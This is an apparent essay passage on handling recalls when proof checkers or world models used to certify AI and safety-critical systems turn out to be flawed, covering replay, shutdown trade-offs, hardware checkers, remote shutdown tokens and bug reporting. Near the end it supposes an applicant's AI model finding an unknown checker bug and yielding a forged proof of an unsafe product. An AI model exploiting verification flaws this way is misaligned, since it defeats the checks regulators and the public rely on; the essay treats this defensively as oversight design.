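De Moura warns that the current way of using outside checkers doesn't scale to the largest projects. At least one Lean project already exceeds 50 million lines, and people are proposing libraries of more than a billion lines. Lean has to export a whole development before an outside checker can read it. He wants binary export formats, which computers read more efficiently, and incremental checking, so that a checker can skip what it has already checked.

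Incremental checking would save less in a recall than in daily use, because a repaired checker can't rely on anything the faulty one accepted. It would still help if many certificates used the same library, because the repaired checker could check the library once and then check only the product-specific part of each proof.

### When the specification or world model is wrong

If the error is in the specification or world model, replaying the old proofs would give false reassurance, because it would prove the same wrong statement again. For example, if all 400 systems were robot arms certified with a world model that gave their braking rate as 5 metres per second squared instead of 2.5, both checkers would still accept all 400 proofs.

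Once the authority had corrected the model, every maker would need a new proof. If 260 of the controllers brake 35 centimetres from the marked zone, their makers could supply a new proof without changing them, but the other 140, which brake at 25 centimetres, would have to be changed first. If an assessor needed five days for each arm, 20 assessors would take 100 working days to assess all 400, compared with one night if the checker had been at fault.

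AI could speed up the proof-writing. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, Claude proved about 30,300 theorems in 11 days for a project that people had expected to take years. Someone would still have to measure how the brakes perform with heavy castings, decide how much margin to allow, and check whether the model has other, similar mistakes. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* leaves such gaps to governance and risk management.

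Correcting a specification may also mean reopening a political decision, because Dalrymple and colleagues want collective deliberation to decide which risks are acceptable. Engineers could probably agree on an amendment quickly if the old specification omitted the possibility that an arm can drop its load. If it allowed a level of risk that the public now rejects, the authority might need a new consultation before makers knew what to prove.

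### What deployed systems do in the meantime

The least disruptive precaution is to stop accepting new proofs verified by the flawed checker. New proofs are a greater concern because anyone who reads the advisory can try to forge one, whereas systems already in service were certified before the bug was public. Pausing new approvals for a few days delays some products but doesn't shut down any existing systems.

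For systems already in service, the authority can order an immediate stop, allow restricted operation, or let them continue until a deadline. The choice depends on the harm from each course. Let *q* be the chance that a system is actually unsafe, *h* the expected daily harm from an unsafe system, and *s* the expected daily harm from switching one off. Stopping does less harm than continuing when:

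*q* × *h* > *s*

For a DNA synthesiser, *h* could be enormous, since an escaped pathogen might kill millions of people. A few idle days would mostly delay experiments, so the authority should stop the synthesiser at once even if *q* is tiny.

Restrictions suit a system whose danger depends on something the operator can limit. If the robot arms move at 0.8 metres per second instead of 1, an arm carrying a heavy casting travels 8 centimetres before the brakes engage and about 13 while braking. It stops within 21 centimetres, so even the controllers that brake at 25 centimetres are safe, and the arms lose only a fifth of their top speed. This works because the authority knows what the error is. When the bug is in the checker, the authority doesn't know which claims are false, so it has less idea what to restrict. The authority could fall back on a simpler operating mode with a proof that a different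 checker has accepted.

A deadline makes more sense when people depend on the system. Suppose the 400 systems control hospital ventilators. Suppose also that one in 200 is unsafe, and that each unsafe system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day of seriously harming a patient. Then *q* × *h* is 5 in a million. If switching a system off has a 1-in-10,000 chance each day of seriously harming a patient, shutting them all down would do 20 times as much harm as leaving them all running.

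After the replay, only 18 systems are still in doubt. If 2 of them are unsafe, *q* rises to one in nine and *q* × *h* rises to about 11 in 100,000, which is now slightly more than the harm from switching one off. The authority should therefore let all 400 run overnight, then move the doubtful 18 to manual control or other equipment.

Switching systems off together also does more harm than the same shutdowns would at different times. A hospital that loses its ventilator controllers can borrow staff from other hospitals or transfer patients to them, but not if they all lose theirs on the same morning. The same goes for power grids, ambulance dispatch and any other service whose backup plan relies on a neighbour that still works. The authority should stagger shutdowns of these services even if each one is justified on its own.

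### When the checker is built into the hardware

A flawed checker is easiest to replace when it is ordinary software. Keel, the verified replacement for the faulty checker in Linux, reads the same certificates, so an operator could switch to it and keep all the stored proofs. In tests by Cai and colleagues, Keel also accepted 16 valid certificates that the old checker had rejected.

If the old checker had been built into a chip's fixed circuits, Cai and colleagues' forged certificates would have worked on every such chip until someone replaced it. Replacing the chip might take months in a data centre and might be impossible in a satellite or a medical implant.

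Makers could avoid this by allowing updates, but whoever controls the updates then controls what the hardware will run. They could approve a dangerous AI system or lock out a competitor's safe one, and no proof would prevent it. Tegmark and Omohundro partly anticipate the problem with "provable meta-contracts", which are rules in secure hardware that govern changes to other rules, such as a voting procedure for updates.

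A meta-contract could fail along with the checker, though. If the hardware confirms that an update obeys the voting rule by checking a proof, an attacker who can prove False can also prove that the vote took place. The power to replace the checker therefore has to depend on something other than the checker, such as digital signatures from several organisations.

Suppose seven organisations each hold a key, and any five can approve an update. If each has an independent 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least five are corrupt is about 6 in a million. If each instead has a 5% chance of being unreachable in an emergency, the chance that fewer than five can sign is about 0.4%. Requiring more signatures makes abuse less likely and delay more likely. The organisations may not be independent if they answer to the same government or use the same security software.

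Tegmark and Omohundro also suggest that an operating system could keep a record of which proofs it has checked, so that it checks each program only once. After a soundness bug, operators would have to delete that record as well as repair the checker. Otherwise a program with a forged proof would keep running because the flawed checker had already accepted it.

Each program carries its proof, so once the memory is empty, every machine would recheck its own programs and the authority would hardly need to organise a replay. But a program that failed the check wouldn't start again, whatever it controlled. In the invented recall, that would switch off 18 systems before anyone had weighed the harm to patients, even though at least 12 of them have true safety claims.

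A remote shutdown could be more selective. In one of Tegmark and Omohundro's designs, hardware needs a steady supply of short-lived digital tokens to keep working, and a regulator could issue them to approved projects. After a recall, the regulator could withhold tokens from systems still in doubt and keep supplying the rest. The tokens would also create a new common-mode failure, since an outage at the issuer would eventually stop every system that depends on it. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a similar danger with hardware that erases its keys when it detects tampering, because an attacker could disable it by triggering the erasure.

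### Public finders and quiet exploiters

A recall depends on somebody reporting the flaw. The most likely finders are the checker's developers, outside researchers, and companies with strong AI models, including those applying for certificates. An authority could require developers and certificate holders to report any suspected flaw within a few days, as aviation and the EU's security scheme already do. For an AI company, the duty should cover bugs its models find in the checker during training or testing.

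Outsiders have no duty to report flaws, so reporting has to be easy. Kumar's false proof was public for three days before Lean's developers had a fix. The delay caused some embarrassment for a mathematical library, but in a certification scheme anyone could have copied the method during those days. Brossard noted that Lean's developers had not published a security policy or enabled private reporting on GitHub, which hosts Lean's code.

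Official vulnerability databases can also be slow. On 22 July 2026, Lean's developers fixed the stray-variable bug that Patrick Hulin had found. NVD's *CVE-2026-72711 Detail*, an entry in a US government database, describes this bug. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-72711* (2026), the official record came out on 24 August, 33 days after the fix. OffSeq also lists 4.32.2 as the repaired version, although 4.32.1 already had the fix. An authority would do better to get its notices directly from the developers.

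When someone reports a bug publicly, the authority gets a working example, a date and usually a list of affected versions. It gets none of these when someone exploits the bug without reporting it. Suppose a company's proof search fails for months because its product is unsafe, then succeeds because its AI model has found an unknown bug. The company may not realise what happened. If it does, it has a strong reason to say nothing, because the certificate is worth a lot of money.

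The usual signs of an attack would be missing. OffSeq lists no known exploitation of Hulin's bug and no attack traffic on its sensors, but warns that a missing sign "is not evidence of safety". Network sensors couldn't detect a forged proof, because the company would submit it to the authority like any other applicant.

The authority still has the stored proofs. If it replays them all every month on the latest checkers, a forged proof will fail soon after the developers fix the bug it uses, even if nobody has connected that bug with a certificate. For the 400 invented systems, this would take about 133 hours a month on one machine. Replaying proofs wouldn't expose a bug that only the exploiter knows about, so the authority would also need to pay people to search for new bugs, using models at least as strong as the applicants'.
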